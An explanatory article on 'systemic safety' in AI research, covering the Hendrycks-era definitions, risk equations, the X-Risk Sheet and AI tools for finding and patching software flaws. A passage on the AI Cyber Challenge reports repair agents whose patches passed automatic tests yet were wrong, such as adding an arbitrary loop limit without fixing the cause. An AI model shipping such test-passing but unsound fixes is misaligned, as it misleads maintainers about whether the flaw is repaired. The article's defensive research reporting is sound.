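# Systemic safety: machine learning for cyberdefense, institutional decisions and cooperation

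## What systemic safety is and where the idea came from

Systemic safety is the part of AI safety research that deals with hazards in the social and technical surroundings of AI systems rather than inside the models. Researchers in this area use AI to defend computer networks, help governments foresee events, and make it easier for people and AI systems to cooperate. Machine learning researchers developed the idea in 2021 and 2022. Since 2024 the British government has used almost the same name for something broader.

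Most current AI systems are built with machine learning (ML), in which a program learns its behavior from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) doubted that ordinary software engineering practices would work for models, because nobody can repair a model by correcting a few lines of code or test it on every case. The four researchers, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, at Google and at OpenAI, used the term "ML safety" for research meant to help society gain more from its use of machine learning, especially by reducing long-term risks and the risk of rare events that do great damage. They wanted to give working researchers problems they could start on within a few years.

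### Four areas of research

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted these problems into four areas. In robustness, researchers try to build models that keep working when attacked and in situations unlike their training. In monitoring, they look for ways to detect misuse, tell when a model's predictions can be trusted, and discover unexpected abilities. In alignment, they try to build models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although such values are hard to write down as an objective. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people run and use models.

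An example shows why the setting in which a model runs might need its own research area. Suppose a company has trained a model that reliably does what its operators want and refuses to do harm, but the server it runs on has a software flaw that lets a stranger take control of the machine. The stranger can get around the model's training by changing the instructions that reach the model, replacing it with a different model, or copying it and removing the safeguards elsewhere. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) concluded in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that alignment will matter very little if people or other AI systems can hack the aligned system.

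Server security can't replace alignment, because a perfectly secure server does nothing to improve a model with bad goals. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) compares its four research areas to slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another, each with holes in different places, so that a danger that gets through one layer may stop at the next. Server security is therefore worth working on even if it matters no more than alignment, because it can cover a hole that alignment leaves open.

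### The 2021 definition

The paper defines systemic safety research as work that "applies ML to mitigate potential contextual hazards" that could decisively cause machine learning systems to fail or let someone misdirect them. The tool has to be machine learning, so a better lock on the server room would not count. The hazard also has to affect how machine learning systems behave or who controls them, which excludes many social problems that machine learning could help with.

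Hendrycks and colleagues called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and conceded that "techno-solutionism has limitations". They kept to technical projects because they expected most of their readers to be technical people, who could apply their existing skills to them. The restriction to machine learning therefore reflects the intended audience more than any theory about where the danger lies, and other groups, unsurprisingly, later dropped it.

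"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" first called the area "external safety" and described it as using machine learning to address risks to how machine learning systems are handled. A revision of the paper changed the name to "systemic safety", though readers may still see the old one. The new name is better because "external" suggests a clean line between the model and everything else, while the server example depends on how the two connect.

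### The two worked-out examples

The paper developed two lines of work in detail, and the first was cybersecurity. AI systems run alongside conventional software, so anyone who exploits a weakness in that software may gain control of the AI. Some models may also be too dangerous to spread, and their owners can only keep them from being stolen if the computers that hold them are secure. The paper also predicted that AI would change cyberattacks in general. Hacking takes specialized skill, and a model adapted for hacking could sharply lower that barrier. Possible targets include power grids and other infrastructure.

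In response, the paper proposed that researchers train models to detect intruders, find flaws in code, and eventually write patches to fix them. It advised researchers to stick to clearly defensive techniques, out of concern that attackers might gain a lasting advantage.

In 2021 this was partly guesswork. The 2021 paper called the severity of the risk speculative and noted that little research applied deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models, to cybersecurity. The guess has held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recorded that new AI models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1000%. Both attackers and defenders can use such discoveries, so the figure does not settle who gains, but it does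 show that the subject is no longer hypothetical.

The paper called the other line of work informed decision-making and acknowledged that its approach was speculative. The argument started from nuclear weapons, which are dependable and mostly do what their owners intend. Misunderstanding and political turmoil still brought the world close to catastrophe several times during the Cold War, and the fault lay with the institutions in charge. Suppose the company in the server example has repaired its server and sold the model to a defense ministry. In a crisis, a minister mistakes a rival's military exercise for the start of an attack and orders a response. The model, which is aligned with its operators and has not been hacked, helps carry out a terrible decision.

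Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two kinds of tool for such moments. A forecasting system would estimate the probability of events some months or years away, such as an epidemic or a border clash. People could score its forecasts for accuracy and for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An advisory system, whose task is less well defined, would raise what they called crucial considerations: questions the decision-maker has not asked, risks nobody has listed, and similar past cases. They also saw that such tools could do harm, because officials might rely on them too heavily or take greater risks when a forecast made them feel safe.

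### How cooperation joined the list

The paper described its list as incomplete. It suggested that tools for auditing the AI industry, which might help regulators, could become part of systemic safety. It said only that machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge as a research area".

Within a year, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, listed cooperative AI as a full area of systemic safety alongside cyberdefense and better decision-making, and Woodside and Hendrycks did the same. Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems, people and institutions find and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements. It belongs in systemic safety, which concerns a model's surroundings, because good models can still produce bad results together. Woodside and Hendrycks imagined very powerful AI systems, each fully aligned with one person, whose owners end up in conflicts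 that leave all of them worse off. In the running example, this would be two companies, each with a well-aligned model on a secure server, whose models serve them faithfully in a ruinous fight with each other.

Both 2022 texts also stated a motive that the 2021 paper had kept in the background, which was concern about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Woodside and Hendrycks explained that much of the earlier paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it. An attack on a power grid does not obviously make any AI system fail, so it is unclear whether defending the grid fits the 2021 definition. The 2022 texts argued that large automated attacks could cause political turmoil and conflict between great powers, and that states in such a conflict would have reason to build AI weapons and other devastating technology.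 Each step of this argument can be doubted, but it explains how work on the security of ordinary infrastructure came to be treated as part of AI safety.

### The basic vocabulary

Much of the field's language comes from safety engineering, the discipline that studies accidents in places such as chemical plants and aircraft. A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is the extent to which people or things are subject to it, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to damage from it. For the company with the server, the hazard is the existence of people who would like to take over its model. Its exposure depends on how easily they can reach the machine, for instance over the internet. Its vulnerability includes the flaw in the software and also the lack of any plan for a break-in. Hendrycks and Mazeika combined the three terms in a risk equation, which helps in choosing between projects. (In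 computer security, "vulnerability" usually means the defect in the program itself. "Software flaw" is the less ambiguous name for that.)

Hendrycks and Mazeika also distinguished inherent hazards, which come from the system itself, from systemic hazards, which come from the organization and society around it. The company's model would pose an inherent hazard if it tended to deceive its users. An example of a systemic hazard would be engineers repeatedly putting off repairs to the server because their managers rewarded only new features.

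Engineers describe dangers of this sort using the idea of a sociotechnical system, which means people, organizations, rules and machines working together as one system. The server is part of such a system, along with the firm that wrote its software, the administrator who has to install the patch, the manager who sets the administrator's priorities, and any regulator who might inspect them. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system. Even if the administrator is competent, the patch works and the model is aligned, the system can still be unsafe because no one told the administrator that the patch existed. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) drew seven lessons for AI from decades of engineering work on accidents in automated systems, and honored the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as the pioneer of the approach. Dobbe argued that safety requires design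 and control across technical, social and institutional components together.

A capabilities externality, a term from AI research, is an unintended increase in AI's general capabilities caused by safety research. Suppose that the company trains a model to find flaws in its server's code, and that the training also makes the model better at programming and reasoning of every kind. Hendrycks and Mazeika held that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, since a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but may also do more damage in the wrong hands. They therefore asked researchers to measure how their work affects both safety and general capabilities. The concern is especially strong for forecasting, because prediction is close to what people mean by intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika called forecasting a tentative area, and one that would be less promising as safety work if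 such side effects proved hard to avoid.

### Two meanings of one name

In the 2021 sense, systemic safety means applying machine learning to reduce the hazards around AI systems. The British government gave the phrase another meaning when it set up a grants program for "systemic AI safety" through its AI Safety Institute, a state research body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, risks to people and society depend on both the models and "the systems and infrastructure in which they operate". The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, which opened the program to applicants in October 2024, defined the field as work to understand and mitigate the broader societal risks of AI deployment, "beyond the capabilities of individual models".

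That definition names no particular tool, and the institute welcomed guidelines, monitoring, information sharing and new forms of governance as well as technical solutions. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to show what the program covered. A project to build people's trust in legitimate digital content, even while AI output remains unreliable, was eligible, but further training to make a model's statements more accurate was not, because it works on the model.

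To protect the hackable server, a researcher who follows the 2021 paper would train a model to find the flaw, write the patch or notice the intruder. The British program could fund the same work, but it could also fund projects that need no machine learning, such as a study of how insurers might price the risk of a break-in, or of what a hospital that depends on the company's model should do if the model becomes unavailable. A forecasting tool that helps a government through a border crisis fits the 2021 description better, because bad decisions in a crisis may misdirect AI weapons. The tool doesn't address any risk that comes from the spread of AI through society.

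The two senses overlap, since the institute's texts also mention AI-powered cyberdefense and cooperation between AI agents. But the two seem to have developed largely separately. The eight works that the institute cited in its October 2024 announcement include Dobbe's chapter and several others on AI as a sociotechnical matter, but not the 2021 paper. Both traditions draw on older ideas from safety engineering.

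Later writing makes the distinction even less clear. *Systemic Safety*, a section of the Center for AI Safety's online textbook, keeps AI as the tool but widens the target to real-world dangers that progress in AI may worsen, including engineered pandemics and disinformation. The aim has largely shifted from protecting AI systems from their surroundings to protecting those surroundings from AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses much the same work under the heading "societal readiness", with AI tools that quickly patch critical infrastructure as an example. Casper and Mindermann use "societal resilience" for the monitoring, preparation and response that society needs when prevention fails, which is close to the British sense. Because the labels vary so much, a project's name is a poor guide to its content. It is safer to check which hazard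 the project is meant to reduce, and whether AI is the tool, the source of the danger, or both.

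## Why look beyond the model, and how to choose what to work on

Researchers who want to make AI safer usually start with the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika used what engineers have learned from accidents in other industries to argue that researchers should also work on the model's surroundings. They provided a rough equation for thinking about risks and a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for examining a single project.

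### The argument from accidents

An older way to analyze an accident is to look for its root cause, one broken part or one mistake that set off a chain of events. The remedy is to strengthen the part or put a barrier along the chain. A reviewer who thinks this way about AI will ask researchers which failure their project prevents and turn down anyone who can't name one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this demand was a mistake, because causes in complex systems act on one another. For example, if a plant's managers cut maintenance to save money and nothing goes wrong for a year, they might decide the maintenance was unnecessary and cut more. When a valve then sticks, replacing it fixes the last event in the chain but not the managers' habit. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore wanted analysts to ask how each factor contributed to a failure, including competition, the cost of safety features, the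 resources of safety teams and the judgment of leaders. A reviewer who accepts only direct links would reject work on all of these, even though each can contribute to many failures.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes an accident that fits this picture, the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery. An emergency drum was too small, and alarms and level sensors did not work because the company had put off maintenance. The control board did not give operators accurate information. Trailers stood too close to a unit that handled highly hazardous material. Managers did not welcome reports of safety problems and ignored warning signs. Few of these problems were random breakdowns, and no single repair would have fixed them all.

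Leveson sorts the causes of accidents into three levels: events, such as a release of toxins; the conditions that produced them, such as a badly designed valve; and the systemic factors that let those conditions arise, such as complacency or pressure to produce. Leveson expects work on systemic factors to improve overall safety the most, because they recur across an organization or industry, while the events are usually specific to one accident.

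Competition and deadlines are among the recurring factors in accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed with unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a smaller sign of deadline pressure at NASA. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the International Space Station, while managers maintained that safety came first.

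These cases show that organizations contribute to accidents. They are weaker evidence of how much safer an organization becomes when it removes one contributing factor, because investigators start from disasters and work backward, and many firms with tight deadlines never have an explosion. According to Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of a 2004 paper by Leveson, investigators choose where to stop tracing causes back, and they usually choose a convenient point. This applies whether they stop at the valve or at management. Leveson also acknowledges that scientific comparisons between the newer methods and the traditional ones are only beginning.

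This argument also does not lead directly to the projects that Hendrycks and Mazeika favored, because a program that detects intruders does not make a company's rivals any less threatening. They connected the two by arguing that if researchers make a safety feature cheaper today, a hurried company is more likely to include it later. This is plausible, but it makes the case for machine learning research narrower than the case for caring about organizations.

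### The risk equation

To compare a fix to the model with a fix to its surroundings, it helps to split the risk into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika used this equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here "hazard" covers both how common and how severe a danger is. Managers at a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the equation notional, and the multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact. Putting numbers in is still useful, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement.

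Anyone who copies a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without its owner's permission. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves make 20 serious attempts a year to steal one company's parameters, and that a successful theft does $100 million of damage. Half of the attempts reach a machine that holds the parameters (exposure 0.5), and one in ten of those succeeds (vulnerability 0.1). The expected damage is 20 × $100 million × 0.5 × 0.1, or $100 million a year.

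| Measure | Damage per theft | Exposure | Vulnerability | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 million |
| Train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove | $70 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | $70 million |
| Keep fewer copies and detect unusual copying | $100 million | 0.2 | 0.05 | $20 million |
| Both | $70 million | 0.2 | 0.05 | $14 million |

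Securing the servers beats training the model here because of the figures chosen. If the training left a stolen model able to do only $5 million of damage, it would bring the total down to $5 million and easily be the better choice. A project's value also depends on what other people have already done. The training saves $30 million a year on its own, but only $6 million once the servers are secure.

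In practice the parts also affect each other. Thieves who can no longer get in over the network may bribe an administrator instead, and the real saving would then be smaller than the table shows.

Hendrycks and Mazeika extended the equation by dividing the result by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to respond and recover. If the company and the police could halve the damage after a theft, the ability to cope would be 2 and the original $100 million would become $50 million. People who lose control of a very powerful AI system may have no ability to cope at all, which would mean dividing by zero, so Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is infinite. But if every project that affects the risk of such a catastrophe has infinite value, the equation can no longer rank those projects.

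Another of their measures, "nines of reliability", works better. An event that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, an extra nine also makes a civilization last ten times longer on average. Counting nines brings the comparison back to probabilities, which stay finite even when the loss would be permanent.

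### From a hazard to a project

To choose a target, a researcher might start with a hazard as specific as the one in this example, an outside group copying the parameters of a powerful model, because a category like "cyberattacks" is too broad to guide anyone. The researcher would then trace the factors that make the theft more likely or more harmful and place each at one of the three levels Hendrycks and Mazeika used: the individual AI system, the organization that operates it, and the wider society. They put model theft itself at the operator's level, but its contributing factors occur at all three.

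| Level | Factor that contributes to theft or its harm | Possible project |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Thieves can easily remove the model's safeguards | Safeguards that survive further training |
| Operator | Too many machines hold copies, and nobody notices large transfers | A detector for unusual copying |
| Society | Rivals race to release models, and no rule makes companies report thefts | Reporting rules, or tools for auditors |

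The levels are useful mainly for identifying who has to act. A research team can build the detector, but only the company can install it, and neither can pass a law. A team with machine learning skills would probably pick the detector and could begin with simulated thefts on a small test network. This would follow Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to study small present-day versions of future problems. They reasoned that researchers progress faster when they can measure results and discard ideas that fail.

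### An X-Risk Sheet for the detector

"X-risk" is short for existential risk. The sheet has fifteen questions, eight of them tick boxes where a tick is a warning sign. For a model that watches the data leaving a company's servers and raises an alarm when someone copies an unusual amount, a filled-in sheet might look like this, with the questions shortened:

1. How does the work reduce existential risk? It makes a powerful model harder to steal and misuse.
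2. Which hazards does it affect directly? Theft of the model and malicious use afterward.
3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? The quality of monitoring tools and incident reports, and the cost of a safety feature.
4. What disaster could it prevent? Thieves copy a model that can help design a biological weapon, strip its safeguards and use it.
5. Are the results fragile? Yes, until the team has tested the detector against attackers who know how it works.
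6. Is it implausible that a machine could do the task much better than people? No. Nobody can read all the traffic on a large network.
7. Does the method depend on reliable people? Yes. Somebody has to answer the alarm at three in the morning.
8. Does it cost much in capability or profit? No, if false alarms are rare.
9. Why does it help safety more than general capabilities? A detector that learns only from network traffic gets no better at reasoning or writing code.
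10. How could it speed up AI or add to existential risk? A company that trusts the detector might build a more dangerous model sooner, and a repressive government could adapt it to watch dissidents.
11. Is the task a usual subject of capabilities research? No.
12. Does the work advance general goals such as prediction or classification? Arguably yes, since the detector classifies traffic.
13. Does general intelligence strongly predict human skill at the task? The team doesn't know, so it leaves the box empty.
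14. Does the safety gain come from advancing AI in general? No, unless the team first trains a better general model to read the traffic.
15. Is anything else uncertain? The detector may miss an employee who copies the parameters in small pieces over several months.

The reasoning behind Question 6 is that if no machine could do much better than people, a future AI with human-level ability would solve the problem anyway, so today's research would add little.

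Question 12 leaves a lot to judgment. It also covers efficiency, planning and optimization, so a strict reader could tick the box for almost any machine learning paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it empty on a sample sheet for a paper about detecting anomalies, because such work had so far done little to improve how models are trained. They wrote that paper with a colleague, and two of their five sample sheets cover their own work. The sheet has no pass mark, and no single answer is decisive.

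Researchers do admit some drawbacks when they fill in the sheet. In the sample sheet for a paper that tests the morality of AI agents in text adventure games, Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded that their team had modified a popular software library to make a language model produce text faster, which helps capabilities research. They judged the effect small. An outside reviewer might be harsher on question 10, and it would be sensible to ask one.

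The answers to question 3 need particular care. The guide to the sheet lists contributing factors such as redundancy, and it also draws on studies of "high reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues dispute the theory behind these studies. They argue that its main examples, such as air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers, are well understood and have slack built in, and that some of the lessons drawn from them could cause accidents elsewhere. Extra safety equipment can also be a hazard. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A researcher who answers question 3 with "redundancy" therefore still has to show that this plausible benefit is real.

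### The 2022 ratings

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated twelve research problems, giving each one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much risk would disappear if researchers made substantial progress. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets, and tractability is how much progress more resources would probably buy. The ratings for systemic safety, the work on a model's surroundings, were as follows:

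| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

They wanted researchers to consider the product of the three factors, and warned against dismissing a problem just because other people already work on it. Multiplying the dot ratings gives only a rough comparison, but the products are 18, 12 and 9. Cyberdefense, at 18, ties for first among all twelve problems with three kinds of alignment research.

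Woodside and Hendrycks explained the ratings in the same year. Cyberdefense got only two dots for importance because reckless groups that fail to steal a powerful system may be able to build one themselves. It got three for tractability because it applies existing machine learning and doesn't necessarily need new fundamental research. Better forecasts and advice for leaders could help with AI, but would not solve any fundamental safety problem alone. Cooperative AI got three dots for importance because it is the part of systemic safety aimed most directly at existential risk. It got one for tractability because experiments in which several AI agents make long series of decisions were very difficult.

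Some of this was weakly supported even then. Cyberdefense was called neglected because security researchers lacked computing power, which is a reason for slow progress but weak evidence of how many people work on the problem. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that few researchers worked on cooperative AI. A reader replied that Google Scholar listed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning from 2020 alone, and asked whether that work counted. Whether it does depends on how narrowly one defines cooperative AI.

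Several of the ratings are out of date. Cyberdefense is no longer neglected, since AI developers, security firms and governments all work on it, and the jump in discovered software flaws recorded in the 2026 Singapore Consensus has made it urgent. With one dot for neglectedness, its product would fall from 18 to 6. The 2022 judgment that forecasting was largely beyond current models is also outdated, since language models now make forecasts that researchers score against those of skilled people. Experiments on cooperation have become much easier because researchers can have language models bargain in plain English instead of training agents from scratch. Easier experiments don't guarantee useful results, but a second dot for tractability would raise cooperative AI to 18 and reverse the order.

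The importance ratings have held up better, since they depend less on what models can do. Even so, Hendrycks and Mazeika meant the method for individuals deciding what to do next, and warned that it does not suit whole research communities or grantmakers. If everyone left the crowded problems at once, those problems would become neglected.

### Where to draw the line

If indirect effects count, almost any project can qualify as safety work. Faster chips, for example, would let defenders run bigger detectors. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept indirect work but set a limit based on capabilities externalities. They say researchers should show that a project improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. Some critics conclude that indirect work is not safety work.

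They illustrated this with image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to be better at detecting pictures unlike any in their training data. A researcher who builds a more accurate classifier can therefore report a safety gain that would have come anyway. Under the limit, the researcher has to improve detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study safety properly. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of other people will build those models, and that there is enough safety work to do in the meantime.

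The limit excludes the faster chips but not the coffee, because the coffee has no effect on AI capabilities. To exclude the coffee, a reviewer has to estimate how much risk it removes, which requires some account of how the project leads to fewer failures. This brings back part of the demand that Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected. The reasonable compromise is to accept a long or branching path from a project to a safer world, provided the researcher describes it.

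Describing how a project would prevent harm can change our judgment of it. For the theft detector, the path is short. The alarm sounds and someone stops the copying. For protecting power grids, the path to preventing an AI catastrophe is the longer chain described earlier, in which a cyberattack leads to political turmoil, then great-power war, then AI weapons and finally catastrophe. If each of those four steps had a one in ten chance of following from the one before, a large attack would end in catastrophe one time in 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika could fairly reply that a single chain understates the danger, because turmoil can do harm by many routes. The researcher should then name some of those routes. Woodside and Hendrycks recorded the objection that securing particular AI models may be necessary but better computer security in general isn't useful for reducing existential risk. The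 objection goes too far if the other routes are likely, but it is a good reason to rank the detector above the power grid when existential risk is the concern.

The limit is also harder to apply than it was in 2022. Researchers could measure an image classifier's general ability by its accuracy on a standard test. A model's skill at finding software flaws is harder to separate from its general ability, because the same training can make it a better programmer. Woodside and Hendrycks expected much of the work in cyberdefense to be engineering that left the underlying models alone. That is still true of a team that runs an existing model over its own code, but not of a team that trains a stronger programming model to find more flaws.

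A project that stays within the limit can still help attackers. To prevent this, Hendrycks and Mazeika repeated the 2021 advice to stick to clearly defensive work. They preferred threat detectors to automated penetration testers, which break into a network to show its owner the weak points. A program that finds software flaws is harder to classify as defensive, since an attacker can run it as easily as the owner can.

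## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until a repair is running on the affected machines. Suppose the server from the earlier example opens image files with a free library, a reusable piece of software maintained by one volunteer. The library never checks whether the length recorded in a file is correct. An attacker who sends a file with a false length can make the library write data where it shouldn't, and may be able to take over the server. To prevent this, someone has to scan the code, confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, tell the volunteer, write and test a patch, and get everyone who uses the library to install it.

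AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have made the scanning far cheaper and faster. The later stages have sped up much less, especially for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

### Scanning the code

Programmers could search for flaws automatically long before language models existed. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. To test an image library, the tool starts with ordinary pictures, changes a few bytes at random, and keeps any altered file that makes the library run code it hadn't run before. Random changes rarely trigger a flaw in code that runs only after a strict check. For instance, if the library first decompresses the file, almost every altered file fails at that step.

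A language model can read code, notice an unchecked length and work out what kind of file would reach it. Agents combine this with fuzzing. The agent looks for suspicious places in the code and writes a short script that produces test files meant to reach them. The fuzzer then varies those files, and the agent uses the results to decide where to look next. A file that gets close to the flaw without causing a crash is still useful, because the fuzzer may need to change it only slightly to cause one.

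The largest controlled test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran with its counterpart for health. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the competition's records. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They made most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that the models could not just reproduce answers from their training data.

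According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. These totals pool the work of seven systems, so a company that installs one of them should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws.

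The average cost was about $152 per competition task. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison slightly favors the AI systems, because companies pay bounties for real flaws, while the $152 is an average per task rather than per flaw found or repaired.

To see how much of this success came from language models, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same programs. It caught 34 of the 63 flaws by itself, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks where the systems were told which lines had recently changed, which narrows the search a great deal. Language models helped most when an input had to follow complicated rules, such as those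 of a PDF or a spreadsheet. They still failed when they had to carry out several steps of encryption without a mistake.

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to the failure of two strong competitors' systems. Such failures are easy to overlook outside a competition, because a crashed scanner reports no flaws, just as a working one does when the code is clean. People still have to set up the scan, check that it ran and decide which code is worth scanning.

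Models have improved greatly since that final. Google had already built Big Sleep, an agent that found flaws in the part of its Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. In early 2026 Chrome's security team built a new agent around Google's Gemini model. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the new agent found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker trick the browser into reading files on a user's computer. The team scans the same code several times because a model may find a flaw that it missed on earlier scans. Fuzzing remains useful for flaws that depend on odd interactions between distant parts of the program.

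### Confirming that a flaw is real

A model can fluently describe a flaw that doesn't exist. The best check is to trigger the flaw, for example with a file that crashes the image library on an isolated computer. OpenAI's agent for this work, Codex Security, drafts a description of what a program does and what it trusts, searches for flaws, and tries to trigger them before reporting them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that false alarms had fallen by more than half during the agent's trial period. In 30 days, the agent had scanned 1.2 million code changes and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Those counts come from the tool itself, and the outside evidence was much smaller, consisting of 14 entries in CVE, the standard public catalog of software flaws.

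The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how well an AI tool is adapted to the system it searches. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks at first found that about 30% of the reports from several leading models were wrong. The rate fell after the company adapted the models to the systems they were searching.

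The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which staff met every week to scan the government's own public code. The teams tried several ways of filtering out false alarms. One used a chain of six agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. In one case the chain lowered the rating of a finding after tracing a backup mechanism that limited the damage. A person then checked every line of the results. Another team ran traditional scanners first and gave their output to a model as a list of leads. The organizers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams structured the work.

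In a month, the pilot produced 407 findings across nine organizations for £13,000 in model charges, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. Some were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had contained, but others were serious. One let a stranger run commands on a government system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

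By October, two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Some of these "potential" vulnerabilities may have needed no repair, so the total is not necessarily the number of patches. Still, the pilots are good evidence that an ordinary organization can use these tools on its own code at low cost.

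### Ranking flaws and telling the maintainer

The severity of a flaw depends on what an attacker could gain from it and how easily the attacker could reach it. A crash in an image library matters much more on a public server than in a photo album that never goes online, but a model given only the library's code can't determine where the library is used. Google therefore asks Chrome's developers to add files that explain which parts of the browser trust which others. After one agent reports flaws, a second uses these files to critique the findings, and developers can overrule the severity rating.

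A model can find a real flaw but overrate its severity. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing to let selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacks for general release. By May 22, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were that serious. If maintainers had relied on the model's ratings, they would have given the other 493 real flaws too high a priority. A model can also underrate flaws, because an attacker may be able to combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

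The finder then normally tells the maintainer in private and allows 90 days for a repair before publishing the details. Sending a report takes little effort, but reading one can take hours. Maintainers told OpenAI that they had plenty of reports and that too many were poor. The volume strained even Google, whose Chrome browser had received more reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. The Chrome team used to spend from five minutes to more than half an hour sorting each one. Software now discards duplicates, tries to reproduce the problem and passes the report to the right developer, which Google estimates saves hundreds of hours a month.

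Keeping a flaw private is also less safe than it used to be. In June 2026 OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a program to help open-source projects, as part of a wider cybersecurity effort (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Through the program, the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. An attacker could have found it too. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections for websites before the announcement. The whole effort took about two months.

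### Writing and testing a patch

A patch for the image library might be a single line that rejects any file with an impossible length. To write one, an agent traces the crash to its cause, proposes a change, rebuilds the program, and tries the dangerous file again. It also runs the project's usual tests to see whether anything else broke. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch and repeats the process.

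A patch can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two general repair agents a working demonstration of each of the 63 planted flaws and had experts read the patches that passed the automatic tests. The experts found that 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Some patches stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges, which no test had checked. One created a new flaw by removing an instruction to release memory.

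The two highest-scoring finalists did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Accurate systems tended to test a patch against several dangerous inputs, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model review the result. The experiment with the general agents used an early-2025 model or its nearest available substitute, so current agents probably make fewer mistakes. But even with better models, a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test. A bad patch often comes to light later, when a user complains or an attacker exploits the same flaw again. That's why a person who knows the program usually still reads the patch.

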